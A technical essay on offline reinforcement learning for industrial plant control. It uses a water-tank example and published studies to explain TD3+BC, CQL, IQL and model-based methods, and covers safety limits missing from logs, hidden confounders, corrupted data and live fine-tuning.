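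TD3+BC combines TD3, an off-policy algorithm much like soft actor-critic but without the entropy bonus, with behaviour cloning, which means training a network to imitate the logged actions. The critic learns as usual. The actor maximises the average over the log of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², with λ = α / (average size of Q)

Here a is the logged action, and α sets the balance between high value and imitation. Its usual setting is 2.5.

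Suppose the log always holds the same action μ(s) in state s. The expression peaks where its slope with respect to the action is zero, which gives

π(s) = μ(s) + (λ/2) · ∂Q/∂a

The new policy is the old controller's action plus a correction, which is λ/2 times the rate at which the estimated value, Q, changes with the action. Suppose the tank's heater could run at any power from −1 (off) to 1 (full). With Q-values near −40, λ is 2.5/40, or about 0.06. If Q rises by 5 points per unit of action, the correction is about 0.16, or 8% of the heater's range.

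That is a small change, and its direction depends on a slope that we can't estimate from the log. A critic that has learned the "heating cools" model would shift the power by a similar amount in the wrong direction. Raising α to 10 would increase the correction to 31% of the range, whether or not its direction is right. Subtracting one point from every reward would shrink the correction to about 2% because it would lower every Q-value by 100, even though the best policy would stay the same.

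Imitation can also fail by itself. *Rule-Based Policy Regularization for Reinforcement Learning-Based Building Control* (2023) tested several offline algorithms on a simulated five-zone building, using a scale on which random actions score 0 and an expert agent scores 100. When the data came from a half-trained agent, TD3+BC scored below 0 in three of six settings, and pure imitation did so in two. A likely reason is that small copying errors lead the policy into states missing from the log, where it has no examples to copy. The study ran each setting only three times and the scores varied widely, but the results show that a policy trained to stay close to a working controller may not work itself.

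The same study developed a variant, RUBICON, for engineers who have the old controller's rules as well as its log. In each training batch, the actor imitates either the logged actions or the rules' actions, whichever the critic rates higher on average. When the study trained RUBICON on a log made by those same rules, the two options were nearly the same, so the method was close to plain TD3+BC. It beat the rules in four of the six settings and averaged 66, against 56 for the rules. A deterministic controller's log can therefore support some improvement. However, this controller moved its setpoints up or down one degree at a time, so its log, unlike a relay's, probably contained similar room temperatures at many different setpoints.

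### Low values for untried actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy free but makes the critic pessimistic. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss. For the tank's two commands, the penalty in each logged state is

c · ( log( e^Q(on) + e^Q(off) ) − Q(logged) )

where c is a weight. The logarithm is close to the higher of the two values, so the penalty is large when the command that the relay did not give looks better.

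If the relay's command was "on", the penalty simplifies to c · log(1 + e^−d), where d is Q(on) − Q(off). This is the loss used in logistic regression to predict a yes-or-no outcome, here the relay's command. The penalty is 5.01c if Q(off) is 5 points higher, 0.69c if the two are equal, and 0.007c if Q(on) is 5 points higher. No row in the log shows the result of "off" in that state, so nothing pushes its value back up. Training raises d until an agent that picks the higher-valued action does what the relay did.

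This argument does not hold exactly for a neural network, because changing one estimate also changes the estimates for similar states and actions. When actions are continuous, the software can only estimate the penalty from a sample of them, ten in the building study. Zhan and colleagues' data-centre testbed was a room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. A CQL agent trained on two months of logs saved energy there but let the cold-air aisle exceed its 22 °C limit, so it had evidently moved away from the logged behaviour. Pessimism about rewards also does not guarantee that temperatures stay within limits, because they affect the calculation only through one term of the reward.

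### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never asks the critic about an action that the log does not contain. It learns three things:

1. A state value V(s), which lies near the top of the Q-values of the actions logged in that state. Training minimises |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s) and 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the best logged value.
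2. A Q-function, with the target r + γV(s′).
3. A policy that imitates the logged actions, each with the weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

Suppose operators in the same boiler state opened a damper half the time, with a value of −40, and left it shut otherwise, with a value of −44. With τ = 0.9, IQL estimates the state's value V as −40.4. With β = 1, it gives opening the damper a weight of 1.49 and leaving it shut a weight of 0.027, so the policy imitates the better choice about 55 times as strongly. IQL can thus improve on inconsistent operators by copying their better decisions.

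A relay is never inconsistent. With one action per state, V(s) equals that action's Q-value for every τ, and every weight is exp(0) = 1. The target becomes r + γQ(s′, a′) with the relay's own next action a′, which is the SARSA target. IQL then calculates what the relay's behaviour is worth and copies the relay, and no choice of τ or β changes this. (A network may treat neighbouring states as one, which would create a little apparent variety near the thresholds.)

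IQL can stay close to the old controller even when the data are varied. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) simulated 100 start-ups of a polymer reactor under PI controllers (PID controllers without the derivative term), with different random tuning for each run. An IQL policy trained on these runs earned 4% more reward than the controllers did on average. It held the temperature closer to its target but the polymer concentration slightly further from its target. Its main benefit was consistency, as the spread in total reward between runs fell from 1,561 to 86.

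### Models of the plant with restricted use

A model fitted to the log lets the agent practise on simulated transitions, but the agent will exploit any situation in which the model predicts better results than the real plant would give. MOPO lowers the simulated reward where the model's predictions are uncertain. MOReL trains several models and ends a simulated run when their predictions diverge.

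For DeepThermal, the coal-plant system, Zhan and colleagues developed a method called MORE, which applies two filters:

1. Fit a simulator to the log. Theirs is a recurrent network with separate blocks for coal grinding, burning and steam, connected in the order of the physical process.
2. Start from a logged state and let the agent's policy run in the simulator for several steps.
3. Add small random disturbances to each simulated state and action, and discard the transition if the prediction varies too much.
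4. Use another network to estimate how common the remaining combinations of state and action are in the log. Leave the rewards of common ones unchanged and divide the rewards of rare ones by a number that grows with their rarity.
5. Train the agent on real and simulated transitions together.

Dividing a reward lowers it only if the reward is positive, as it is in DeepThermal. Dividing the tank's reward of −1.12 by two would raise it to −0.56 and encourage the agent to leave the data.

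With a deterministic log from the plant x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u, the sensitivity filter accepts a command of −8 as readily as the logged −4. This is because, for a linear model with coefficients a and b under equal disturbances to x and u, the prediction's variance is proportional to a² + b², whatever the values of x and u. The false model that fitting software tends to return, with a = 0.60 and b = −0.24, is even less sensitive than the true plant, at 0.42 against 1.06. Checking for disagreement between models may not help either, because several fits by the same software would all return those coefficients. The remaining filter, for rare combinations, lowers the reward for every command except the old controller's.

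Results on simulated robots fit this account. Zhan and colleagues report that MOPO scored 2,177 on a hopping robot when the data came from all stages of another agent's training and averaged 471. When the data came from a single half-trained policy and averaged 1,022, MOPO scored 892. MORE scored 2,100 and 1,264 on the same two datasets, so its filters helped with the narrower data, but its gain over the data's average was much smaller there. Even the half-trained policy chose its actions partly at random, which a relay does not do.

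### What physical knowledge can add

An engineer often knows things the log can't show. In the one-variable plant, every pair of coefficients with a − 0.4b = 0.7 fits the data. If the engineer can calculate from the heater's rated power that b = 0.5, then a must be 0.9, and the old log is enough. Even knowing only that heating warms the plant would rule out two of the three models compared earlier.

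The data-centre system of Zhan and colleagues is the most developed use of this idea on a working plant. It controls the air-cooling units of a server room. Each unit has a fan and a chilled-water valve, so a room with 11 units has 22 actions. The system uses physics in three places.

The reward is the simplest of these. It uses the cube of each fan's speed because fan power is proportional to that cube, so a fan running 10% slower uses 27% less power. Other terms penalise open valves and high temperatures.

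The model's structure also encodes knowledge of the layout. The model is a graph neural network, which links its inputs according to a map. Here, the map links each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units. If two units' commands always rose and fell together, the log alone could not show which one cooled a given aisle, but the map biases the model towards the nearer one.

The third addition is time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics keep the same form if time runs backwards. The system compresses the readings and commands into shorter lists of numbers, z and w. A forward network f predicts how z changes over one step, and a reverse network g starts from the end of the step and predicts the change back. Training penalises the mismatch

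‖ f(z, w) + g(z + f(z, w), w) ‖²

which is zero when the reverse network exactly undoes the forward one. The policy then maximises the TD3+BC objective minus this mismatch, with the critic working on the compressed numbers. The agent may therefore depart from the logged action more readily where the two networks agree.

This check is weaker than its name suggests. The penalty requires only that the calculation be reversible, even though heat passing from a server into the air does not flow back. In the one-variable plant, the true model reverses to x = (x′ − 0.5u)/0.9, and the "heating cools" model reverses to x = (x′ + 0.5u)/0.5. Both have zero mismatch for every command, so the symmetry can't show whether heating warms or cools the plant. It can identify actions for which two networks fitted to the same log give inconsistent results, much as disagreement between several models does.

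Even so, the graph structure and the symmetry appear to have helped. Each reduced errors in predicting the room's temperatures, especially over many steps. On the testbed, a policy trained with the symmetry terms saved more energy than one trained without them, at both low and high server load. Each testbed comparison used single six-hour runs, so chance may account for part of the difference.

### Results from working plants

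The table compares three field projects with one simulated one.

| Plant | Type of test | Source of the data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, two rooms | field, over 2,000 hours | PID controllers | PID in other periods | 14–21% less cooling-unit energy per unit of server energy |
| Coal-fired power unit | field, 1–1.5 hours per test | operators with semi-automatic control | start of the same test | combustion efficiency up by at most 0.31–0.52% |
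| Copper-mine thickener | field and simulation | PID controller designed to collect data | other controllers | tracking error down by over 12% |
| Polymer reactor | simulation, 100 start-ups | PI controllers with random tuning | the same controllers | 29% more reward |

The data-centre trial is the strongest evidence, because the policy controlled the equipment directly and for long periods in 2024. The operator first allowed it to run four units per room, then six, then all of them. In May, with four units, the savings were 14 to 18% compared with PID control earlier the same week. The highest savings, 20 and 21%, came from one or two days of full control in autumn, but were measured against the May baseline. Season and server load may therefore explain part of the difference in savings between partial and full control. In another test, in one room, the policy ran four units for 14 days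 and PID control ran them for the next 14. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load. Cold-aisle temperatures stayed below the 25 °C limit.

The savings cover only the air-cooling units, which used about 4% as much power as the servers in one room and 6% in the other. In the first room, the policy saved about 4 kW, while the servers drew about 550 kW. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves a little wider, which could have shifted some of the energy use to the chilled-water plant. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump frequency or water temperature before and after two handovers, but they did not measure the chillers' energy use.

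The policy was tied to the logged actions, but its savings suggest that it departed substantially from the PID controllers' behaviour. In the first room, it cut the total power of the eleven cooling units by about 17% while controlling only four of them. If all eleven had drawn equal power before and the other seven had not changed, the four units' power use would have fallen by nearly half. Under the cube law, their fans would then have run about a fifth slower.

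The log was probably less narrow than a single relay's log. Several fans had run at almost constant speed for long periods, but the rooms had ten or eleven separately controlled units, and the log covered 15 to 20 months of changing server load. The listed state variables also leave out the PID controllers' accumulated error, so similar states could appear with different commands. The team tuned α between 2.5 and 10 during the experiments and deployed the best-performing version. Live results may therefore have helped them decide how far the policy could safely depart from the log, which they could not have determined from the log alone.

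On the testbed, the team compared its policy with PID control, a model-based controller and several learning agents, including IQL and CQL, running each for six hours at three server loads. Its policy achieved the best energy efficiency without exceeding the temperature limit. This result favours physics-informed training over the standard algorithms, but the test covered only one small room and used the team's own implementation of each competitor.

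The coal-plant evidence is much more limited. Four power stations have deployed DeepThermal, but the published tests come from only one, at loads of 270, 290 and 310 MW. Operators adjusted the plant according to the policy's recommendations, and each reported gain is the largest increase over the starting value within about an hour. The tests had no comparison period without the advice, so attentive operators might have achieved similar gains unaided, or efficiency could have drifted upwards on its own. However, carbon in the ash, oxygen in the flue gas and exhaust temperature all fell, which suggests the improvement was real. Zhan and colleagues estimate that even a half-percent gain at a 600 MW unit saves over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

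The coal data were also more varied than a relay's data, because human operators made many of the control decisions. An offline algorithm can pick out the operators' better responses, provided the log records what they were responding to.

A paste thickener is a large settling tank that turns mine slurry into a dense paste. *Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System Based on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller meant to hold the concentration of the paste at its target. The team collected the training data by running a PID controller it had designed from knowledge of the thickening process, rather than using an old log. It then trained the new controller with a version of batch-constrained Q-learning adapted to a plant whose sensors measure only part of the state. In this method, one network proposes actions like those in the data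 and the critic chooses among them.

If the state were complete and the controller deterministic, that network would have only one action to propose in each state. When the state is partly hidden, the same readings can appear with different PID commands, which gives the critic several actions to choose from. Some of these options may be misleading, because the commands differed for reasons the sensors do not measure. The improvement on the real thickener suggests that the algorithm worked despite this, but it does not show that a log from routine operation would have worked equally well.

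### Simulated start-ups with random tuning

HOFLON, the method that Durkin and colleagues compared with IQL, has no actor. At each step it searches for the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a_prev‖²

The last term discourages abrupt changes from the previous action, a_prev. The term φ measures how unusual a combination of state and action is. It comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the logged combinations. The autoencoder is poor at reconstructing combinations unlike any in the log. The critic learns from the total rewards recorded in each run, so it avoids bootstrapping, as the networks in the chiller trials did. The search took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, which is negligible compared with the reactor's half-hour control interval.

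An engineer can adjust the weights λ₁ and λ₂ without retraining, which a fixed policy doesn't allow. But the penalty φ has the same limit as the other forms of caution. If every run had used the same PI tuning, the autoencoder would have learned that controller's rule, and φ would have penalised any other command.

Durkin and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the controllers' base gains by random factors between 0.3 and 1 in each run. Their log of 20,000 transitions therefore contains sluggish, oscillating and well-behaved start-ups, with different commands in similar states. Few plants retune their loops so often. The random tuning also weakens the baseline, because the average factor was 0.65 and many loops were slower than the base design. A comparison with one well-tuned controller would show more clearly what the method adds. However, Durkin and colleagues state that HOFLON's average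 reward exceeded that of the best run in the log.

The other case is a simulated paper machine changing to a heavier grade of paper. HOFLON controlled ash and moisture more closely than the PI controllers did, but the paper's weight slightly less closely. The reward figures for this case are unreliable because those for the PI controllers and IQL are identical to the ones in the reactor case.

### How often do offline methods beat the old controller?

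Successful projects are more likely to be published than failed ones, so testing many algorithms on the same benchmark tasks gives a better idea of what to expect. Many standard benchmarks use data from several policies on robot tasks, which suits offline algorithms better than a plant log would. Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) built the seven simulated tasks in *NeoRL-2* to resemble industrial conditions, with delayed effects, outside disturbances, safety limits and small datasets. The tasks include water flow through a 100-metre pipeline, insulin dosing and a fusion reactor.

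A deterministic policy generated each dataset. For a task with two masses joined by springs and dampers, the policy was a PID controller whose tuning ranked near the middle of those tried. For most of the other tasks, it was a partly trained soft actor-critic agent. Most datasets contain 100,000 training transitions, equivalent to nearly a year of five-minute steps, but the fusion dataset contains only 2,000.

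In most of the seven tasks in Gao and colleagues' benchmark, current offline algorithms did not significantly outperform the policy that had produced the data. Gao and colleagues had deliberately chosen mediocre policies, so there was room for improvement. The simulators are simple, as they acknowledge, and only one task uses data from a conventional industrial controller. A real plant would probably be harder in some respects, though an engineer there could add physical knowledge that the benchmark's general-purpose algorithms lack.

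*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that a newer algorithm achieved the best result on four of the seven datasets and the highest total score. TD3+BC, the simplest method described here, was the strongest of the earlier methods in the comparison. These results only rank the algorithms against each other, so the top algorithm can still run a plant worse than the PID controller it would replace.

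## Which dangers does a record of safe operation leave out?

A learned policy can lose money by running a plant less efficiently than the old PID controller. It can also damage equipment or injure someone if it takes the plant into conditions the old controller always avoided, and the log may contain no sign of this danger. A good controller and its interlocks keep the plant away from hazards, which also keeps examples of those hazards out of the log. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the process that produced the data also determined which cases could appear in it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in the logs of real systems, and add that people often assume the safety limits without specifying them.

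### A perfect score on the tank's log

Suppose the tank's water must never exceed 70 °C. The temperature in the relay's log peaks at about 62 °C, so an engineer who labels each row "safe" or "over the limit" will label all 525,600 rows in a year "safe". A model that always predicts "safe" scores 100% on those rows, and also on a month of data held back for testing, because the same relay controlled the tank that month. Rules that put the limit at 63 °C, 70 °C or 500 °C score 100% too. A neural network trained on these labels learns to output a risk near zero wherever it has data, and nothing in the training raises its output elsewhere, so it will probably rate water at 95 °C as safe.

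Adding a penalty to the reward formula doesn't help either. An engineer could subtract 1,000 points for every minute above 70 °C, but the log has no rows above that temperature, so every reward in the table stays the same. Offline training on that table would produce the same agent with or without the penalty.

In a year of logged operation, the relay completes about 4,650 heating cycles without overheating the water. If the cycles were independent, a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would put the chance of overheating below about 1 in 1,550 per cycle, with 95% confidence. That limit holds only while the relay controls the tank, so it can't be used to judge the safety of a new policy.

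### States that are still safe but past saving

Some logs contain near misses, which can be misleading in a different way. Suppose the tank has a heavy heating element that goes on warming the water by 3 °C after it switches off. Water at 68 °C with a hot element is within the limit, but no heater command can stop it from reaching 71 °C. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe yet infeasible. In the theory they use, h(s) measures how far state s is over the limit, here T − 70, and the value of a state is

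V(s) = min over policies ( max over time h(sₜ) )

V is the worst violation that follows even under the best possible policy. At 68 °C with a hot element, h is −2 but V is +1. If an operator floods the tank with cold water in time, the temperature never passes 70 °C and every row in the log is labelled safe. If the historian doesn't record the cold-water valve, a tank in this state even appears in the log to cool down by itself.

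Xue and colleagues tested existing methods on such data by removing all unsafe rows from datasets for 17 simulated robot tasks and training six algorithms on the rest. No algorithm met the safety standard on more than three tasks, even though the standard allowed a few violations. Plain imitation failed on all 17, so copying only safe actions did not produce a safe policy. Because the datasets originally contained violations, they probably still included many states close to the limits. The states in a relay's log are further from the limits, so a policy that stays close to the data has more room for error, but an agent that leaves the data has even less to learn from.

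Most methods for safe offline learning assume that the data includes failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) requires some demonstrations that deliberately violate the limits, to show where the safe region ends. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also assumes a dataset with both safe and unsafe runs. A robotics laboratory can crash a small drone to collect unsafe runs, but no boiler operator would agree to risk a boiler for the same purpose.

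### When the operator knows something the log does not contain

Operators respond to a rattle, a smell of hot oil, a phone call or next week's maintenance plan, but the historian stores only what they did. These unrecorded influences are *hidden confounders*. They can make an action seem to cause what the operator was trying to prevent, as when the phone call made extra coal appear to lower the steam pressure.

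Suppose a pressure vessel sometimes rattles before its pressure surges, and a surge may trip the plant. Opening a vent reduces the risk. Operators usually open the vent when they hear the rattle, and they also open it at quiet times for routine tests. The sensors show nothing unusual in either case. The table covers 10,000 hours.

| | Hours with vent open | Trips | Hours with vent shut | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
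| Rattle | 450 | 135 (30%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| No rattle | 450 | 0 | 9,050 | 0 |
| All hours, as logged | 900 | 135 (15%) | 9,100 | 40 (0.4%) |

When the vessel rattles, opening the vent cuts the risk of a trip from 80% to 30%. The agent has only the bottom row, in which trips are 34 times as common with the vent open. It therefore learns to keep the vent shut and predicts about 44 trips in 10,000 hours. This policy would result in 400, because the vessel rattles in 500 of those hours and 80% of them would end in a trip. The operators had 175 trips, and always venting would have resulted in 150.

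This problem differs from poor coverage because both actions appear hundreds of times in the log. Pessimism about rare actions wouldn't correct it, and a log ten times as long would contain the same percentages. The tank's relay can't create the problem, since it acts only on the temperature and its own position, and the log contains both. The variety that operators add to a log therefore often comes with hidden causes. An automatic controller can also introduce them if it uses a signal that the historian doesn't store. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) names legacy systems as one source of hidden confounders.

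### What can be calculated despite a hidden cause

The log still puts limits on the true risk. The vent was open in 9% of hours, with trips in 15% of them. For the other 91%, no one knows how often a trip would have followed if the operator had opened it. Call that unknown share p. The risk under a policy of always venting is then

0.09 × 0.15 + 0.91 × p

Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, the risk lies between 1.4% and 92%. The same calculation for never venting gives 0.4% to 9.4%. The true values, 1.5% and 4%, are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the log which policy is better. More hours of logs would make the 15% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of p.

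Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this worst-case reasoning into Q-learning. Whenever the logged action differs from the one being evaluated, their algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next state. This gives a guaranteed minimum, but it favours whatever the operators did most often. For the vessel, the algorithm would compare 92% with 9.4% and wrongly keep the vent shut, though it would at least not estimate the risk at only 0.4%.

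An engineer can narrow the ranges by assuming that the hidden factor has limited influence on operators' choices. Steier describes how to calculate a range of possible values for a policy from a stated bound on this influence. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, suggests raising the assumed influence step by step to see how fast the policy's worst-case value falls. If a new policy beats the old controller only when the assumed influence is close to zero, the predicted benefit is fragile. People who know the plant have to set the bound, because the log contains no evidence for it.

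Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that even a small hidden influence on each decision can cause an error that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If each of 24 hourly decisions contributed an error of 10% and the errors multiplied, the combined error would be a factor of almost ten. They found the problem more manageable when the hidden factor affects only one decision. On a plant, this might apply if a shift leader picks the day's operating mode from experience and the crew then follows written procedures based on logged measurements.

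### Experiments with hidden causes

In an example from Li and colleagues, an expert player of the video game Pong tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when its opponent was stuck in a corner. The learner trained on the expert's games with the opponent hidden, so shots to the centre looked better than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, ordinary Q-learning averaged 0.10 across 12 Atari games when it learned from the expert's data, and 0.13 when it learned only from its own play. The worst-case algorithm scored 1.04.

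That last result is better than a plant owner should expect. Li and colleagues masked parts of the screen that the expert looked at but that a player doesn't need in order to win, at least in Pong. On a plant, the missing information may be something a good policy can't do without, such as a rattle the operator hears. Li and colleagues also stopped training after a million steps, whereas the learner without expert data began to improve after about three million.

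Juliani and colleagues' experiment is closer to a warm start. They removed sensor readings from simulated robots and used old data, from controllers that had those readings, to guide a new soft actor-critic agent. The agent got extra reward for reaching states with high estimated values based on the old data. Over 18 tasks, with guidance calculated using conservative Q-learning, the agent averaged 85% of the score it reached without old data, so ordinary caution did not prevent the old data from doing harm. Guidance that allowed for hidden causes raised the average to 129%, although the median was only 109%. In one task, where the missing readings were four joint and body angles of a hopping robot, the agent did not learn to hop properly with any method.

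An agent with memory had the highest average, 193%, but a median of 89%. It did very well on a few tasks where it could infer the missing reading from past ones, and poorly on many others. Memory could help with the vessel if a slight pressure change always precedes the rattle, but not if the rattle is the only sign.

Recording a substitute for the hidden factor is a more direct remedy. In three small simulated problems, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even a noisy measurement related to the hidden factor was enough to learn a good policy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) derives a correction for learned plant models that uses such measurements, provided they meet certain mathematical conditions. A plant could fit a microphone to the vessel or require operators to select a reason for each manual command. Neither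 step would fill the gap in existing logs, except where shift notes survive and someone matches them to the data.

### Faults and limits that come with the log

Some actions in the old controller's logs compensate for faults. Suppose a boiler's oxygen probe is stuck at 3%, and the operators keep the air damper further open than usual to make sure the fuel burns completely. After technicians replace the probe, a policy trained to stay close to the logged actions will keep supplying the extra air and wasting fuel to heat it. A policy with more freedom might make the worse mistake of closing the damper, because in its data extra air uses more fuel and never changes the oxygen reading. A boiler with too little air produces carbon monoxide, and a log recorded with plenty of air contains no examples of this.

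Wide safety margins present a similar choice. A pump might never run below 40% speed because an engineer, now retired, found that it vibrated badly around 30%. The log shows no such vibration because the rule worked. The cube law for fans roughly holds for pumps too, so a model will predict that running at 30% instead of 40% uses 58% less power. If the pump has no vibration sensor, the reward would stay high while the bearings wore out. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that physical systems often lack measurements of wear in motors or build-up in pipes. But the operating data would look the same if the margin were left over from a pump scrapped years ago and no longer served a purpose.

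The old rules may also enforce a limit that the new reward omits. Stored water is usually kept near 60 °C, partly because *Legionella* bacteria can multiply in lukewarm water. The relay meets this requirement even though its rule does not refer to bacteria. If an engineer rewards the new agent for saving electricity and penalises it only when the water is too cool for a shower, the agent may let the tank sit at 45 °C for days. Its reward would improve, and no sensor would register the problem. The chiller agent of Luo and colleagues had 83 written constraints, which suggests how much a short reward formula can leave out.

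### What corrupted records do

Besides missing rows, logs contain false ones caused by wrong timestamps and stuck sensors. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of bad data by altering 30% of the data for a range of simulated robot tasks. With random noise in the states alone, conservative Q-learning averaged 10.6 points and implicit Q-learning 24.9. With noise in the states, actions and rewards, their averages fell to 0.9 and 19.0.

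Deleting all the bad rows and no others did not fully restore performance, especially when the dataset was small. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of sequence information. They had more success using one network to detect noisy rows and another to reconstruct them from their neighbours. In the harder test, this raised implicit Q-learning's score from 19.0 to 34.0, but conservative Q-learning's only from 0.9 to 10.2.

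Deliberate changes sometimes did less harm than random ones. In the harder test, implicit Q-learning scored 33.6 with noise designed to mislead the agent and 19.0 with random noise. The order might be reversed with a different algorithm or a better-informed attacker. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes tampering during data collection from changes to stored records. A protected copy of the historian's database can expose later edits, but not a sensor that someone had already tampered with.

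The effects of corrupted data can also stay hidden until the agent starts to explore. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* that policies trained on corrupted data gave small probabilities to many bad actions. Offline evaluation normally uses only the most probable action, so these policies could look sound, but they sometimes chose the bad actions once they began to explore. An algorithm designed to resist corruption scored an average of 58.4 after offline training and 54.9 after further learning with new records that were also corrupted. On one hopping-robot task with noisy sensor readings, its score fell from 78 to 29.

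All these tests used noise that varied from row to row, but a plant's faults tend to be more systematic. A probe that reads 2 °C low for six months produces smooth, consistent data, and a detector that looks for rows unlike their neighbours would probably miss the error.

### Simulated failures and incident records

If the log contains no failures, an engineer can simulate some. Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, does this in four steps:

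1. Fit several models of the system to the safe data.
2. Have a language model turn a written description of the limit into a formula that labels states as unsafe, including some that are merely close to the limit. Check the formula against the safe data and up to 100 real unsafe examples.
3. Start from logged states, let the agent act in the models with some added randomness, and keep the runs that end in a violation.
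4. Use these runs to learn which states are past saving, taking the worst prediction of the several models, and train the policy to avoid them.

Adding PROCO to three existing algorithms raised the number of tasks on which they were safe from 2, 1 and 0 out of 17 to 8, 12 and 15, respectively. The agents also earned much less reward. For the safest combination, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale set by the lowest and highest rewards in the data.

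The tank shows why the second step labels states before they reach the limit. Water at 62 °C needs 67 minutes of continuous heating to reach 70 °C, and a learned model's errors accumulate over that many steps. If the formula treats anything above 63 °C as unsafe, the simulation needs to cover only nine minutes. However, the method depends on models fitted to the safe log. If a model has learned that heating has no effect, the simulated tank will never overheat. A simulator based on physical laws avoids that error, but it includes only the failures its designers thought of, and the method still needs a written limit.

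Incident records provide examples of real failures. *SafeMIL* (2025) describes a way to learn from a few runs labelled as bad and a large unlabelled collection that mixes good and bad runs. A plant with a short incident file and a long log has similar data. The file covers only what has already gone wrong, perhaps on equipment that the owner has since replaced. Operators also take emergency action shortly before many incidents, in response to causes that the file does not show, so an agent that learns to avoid everything that preceded a trip may learn to avoid the emergency action. The file may also omit near misses in which an operator prevented an incident without reporting it.

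### Hazard studies and limits outside the policy

In a hazard study, engineers and operators go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature rose too far. This can recover reasons missing from the log, such as the retired engineer's discovery about the pump. It is probably the best source of the written limits that PROCO and similar methods need. But an existing study is based on the old way of running the plant, so one written for operators who change a setpoint twice a day may not cover an agent that changes it 288 times. The team would have to repeat the study for the agent, and even the new study can miss hazards that none of the participants has encountered.

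Engineers can turn the resulting limits into constraints for the agent, but many algorithms satisfy constraints only on average. Bloor and colleagues consider this insufficient for most engineering systems. For example, a tank that exceeds its temperature limit by 10 °C on one day in a hundred has an average excess of only 0.1 °C.

A hard limit outside the policy, such as a thermal cut-out, works regardless of what the agent has learned. But it needs a sensor for the hazard, so it can't protect against bacteria or bearing wear that no one measures. It must also act early enough. With the heavy heating element, a cut-out set to 68 °C would trip too late to keep the water below 70 °C.

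Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a watchdog controller may take over when a policy breaks a limit, but argue that the policy shouldn't rely on it. One reason is that protective devices sometimes fail. Suppose the tank's cut-out fails once in every hundred times it is needed. Under the relay, the tank needs the cut-out about once in ten years, so the cut-out would fail to prevent overheating about once in a thousand years. An agent trained on a log without overheating would not learn from it to avoid the trip temperature. If the agent reached that temperature once a week, the same cut-out would fail to prevent overheating about once every two years.

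## What happens when a pre-trained agent begins to learn on the live plant?

After training an agent on the log, an engineer can leave its policy fixed or fine-tune it on data from the agent's own operation. The new data can fill gaps in the log, but agents often get worse when live learning starts, and some never recover. This decline usually begins with the first updates, when the new data enters the training batches.

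### Why performance falls at the start

During offline training, every row of data comes from the old controller. Once the agent controls the plant, even a small departure from the old behaviour leads to states that the log does not contain. Suppose a tank agent trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the heater on at 62.06 °C, where the relay would have switched it off. The water reaches 62.18 °C, and the reward is −2.18 − 0.50 = −2.68. Switching off at 62.18 °C is worth about −41, but the log has no example of it, and CQL's pessimistic estimate is still −60. The target for keeping the heater on is then −2.68 + 0.99 × (−60), or about −62, when it should be about −43.

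Before live learning, the low estimate helped by steering the agent away from situations the logs did not cover. Now it enters the update targets and lowers the values of states the agent visits regularly. If the engineer keeps using a pessimistic algorithm, its penalty also keeps lowering the values of untried actions, and there are few new rows to correct them. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call this a downward spiral. In their experiments, the values eventually recovered, but only after the policy had deteriorated.

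Uneven changes in the critic's value estimates can damage the policy, because the policy depends only on which action has the highest value. An equal change to every estimate would leave it the same. Suppose the pre-trained policy's action in some state is worth −40, but the critic's pessimistic estimate is −70. While exploring, the agent tries an inferior action worth −50, and live rewards soon correct that action's estimate. The inferior action now looks 20 points better than the good one, so the agent switches to it. This can happen throughout the critic's recalibration, while its estimates adjust to the scale of the rewards the agent actually receives.

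### Cal-QL's floor under the estimates

Cal-QL, a version of CQL designed for later fine-tuning, limits how far pessimism can lower a value. For each logged state, it calculates what the old controller earned from then on, V_old(s), by adding up the discounted rewards in the rows that follow. (With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 rows ahead counts for less than 1%, so the sum can stop there.) The penalty then becomes

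c · ( average of max( Q(s, a), V_old(s) ) − Q(s, logged) )

where the average runs over actions a drawn from the agent's policy. Once Q(s, a) falls below V_old(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, and the penalty stops pushing it down. If the old controller earned −45 in the example, the penalty would stop lowering the good action's value at −45 instead of taking it to −70. The inferior action, at −50, would no longer look better.

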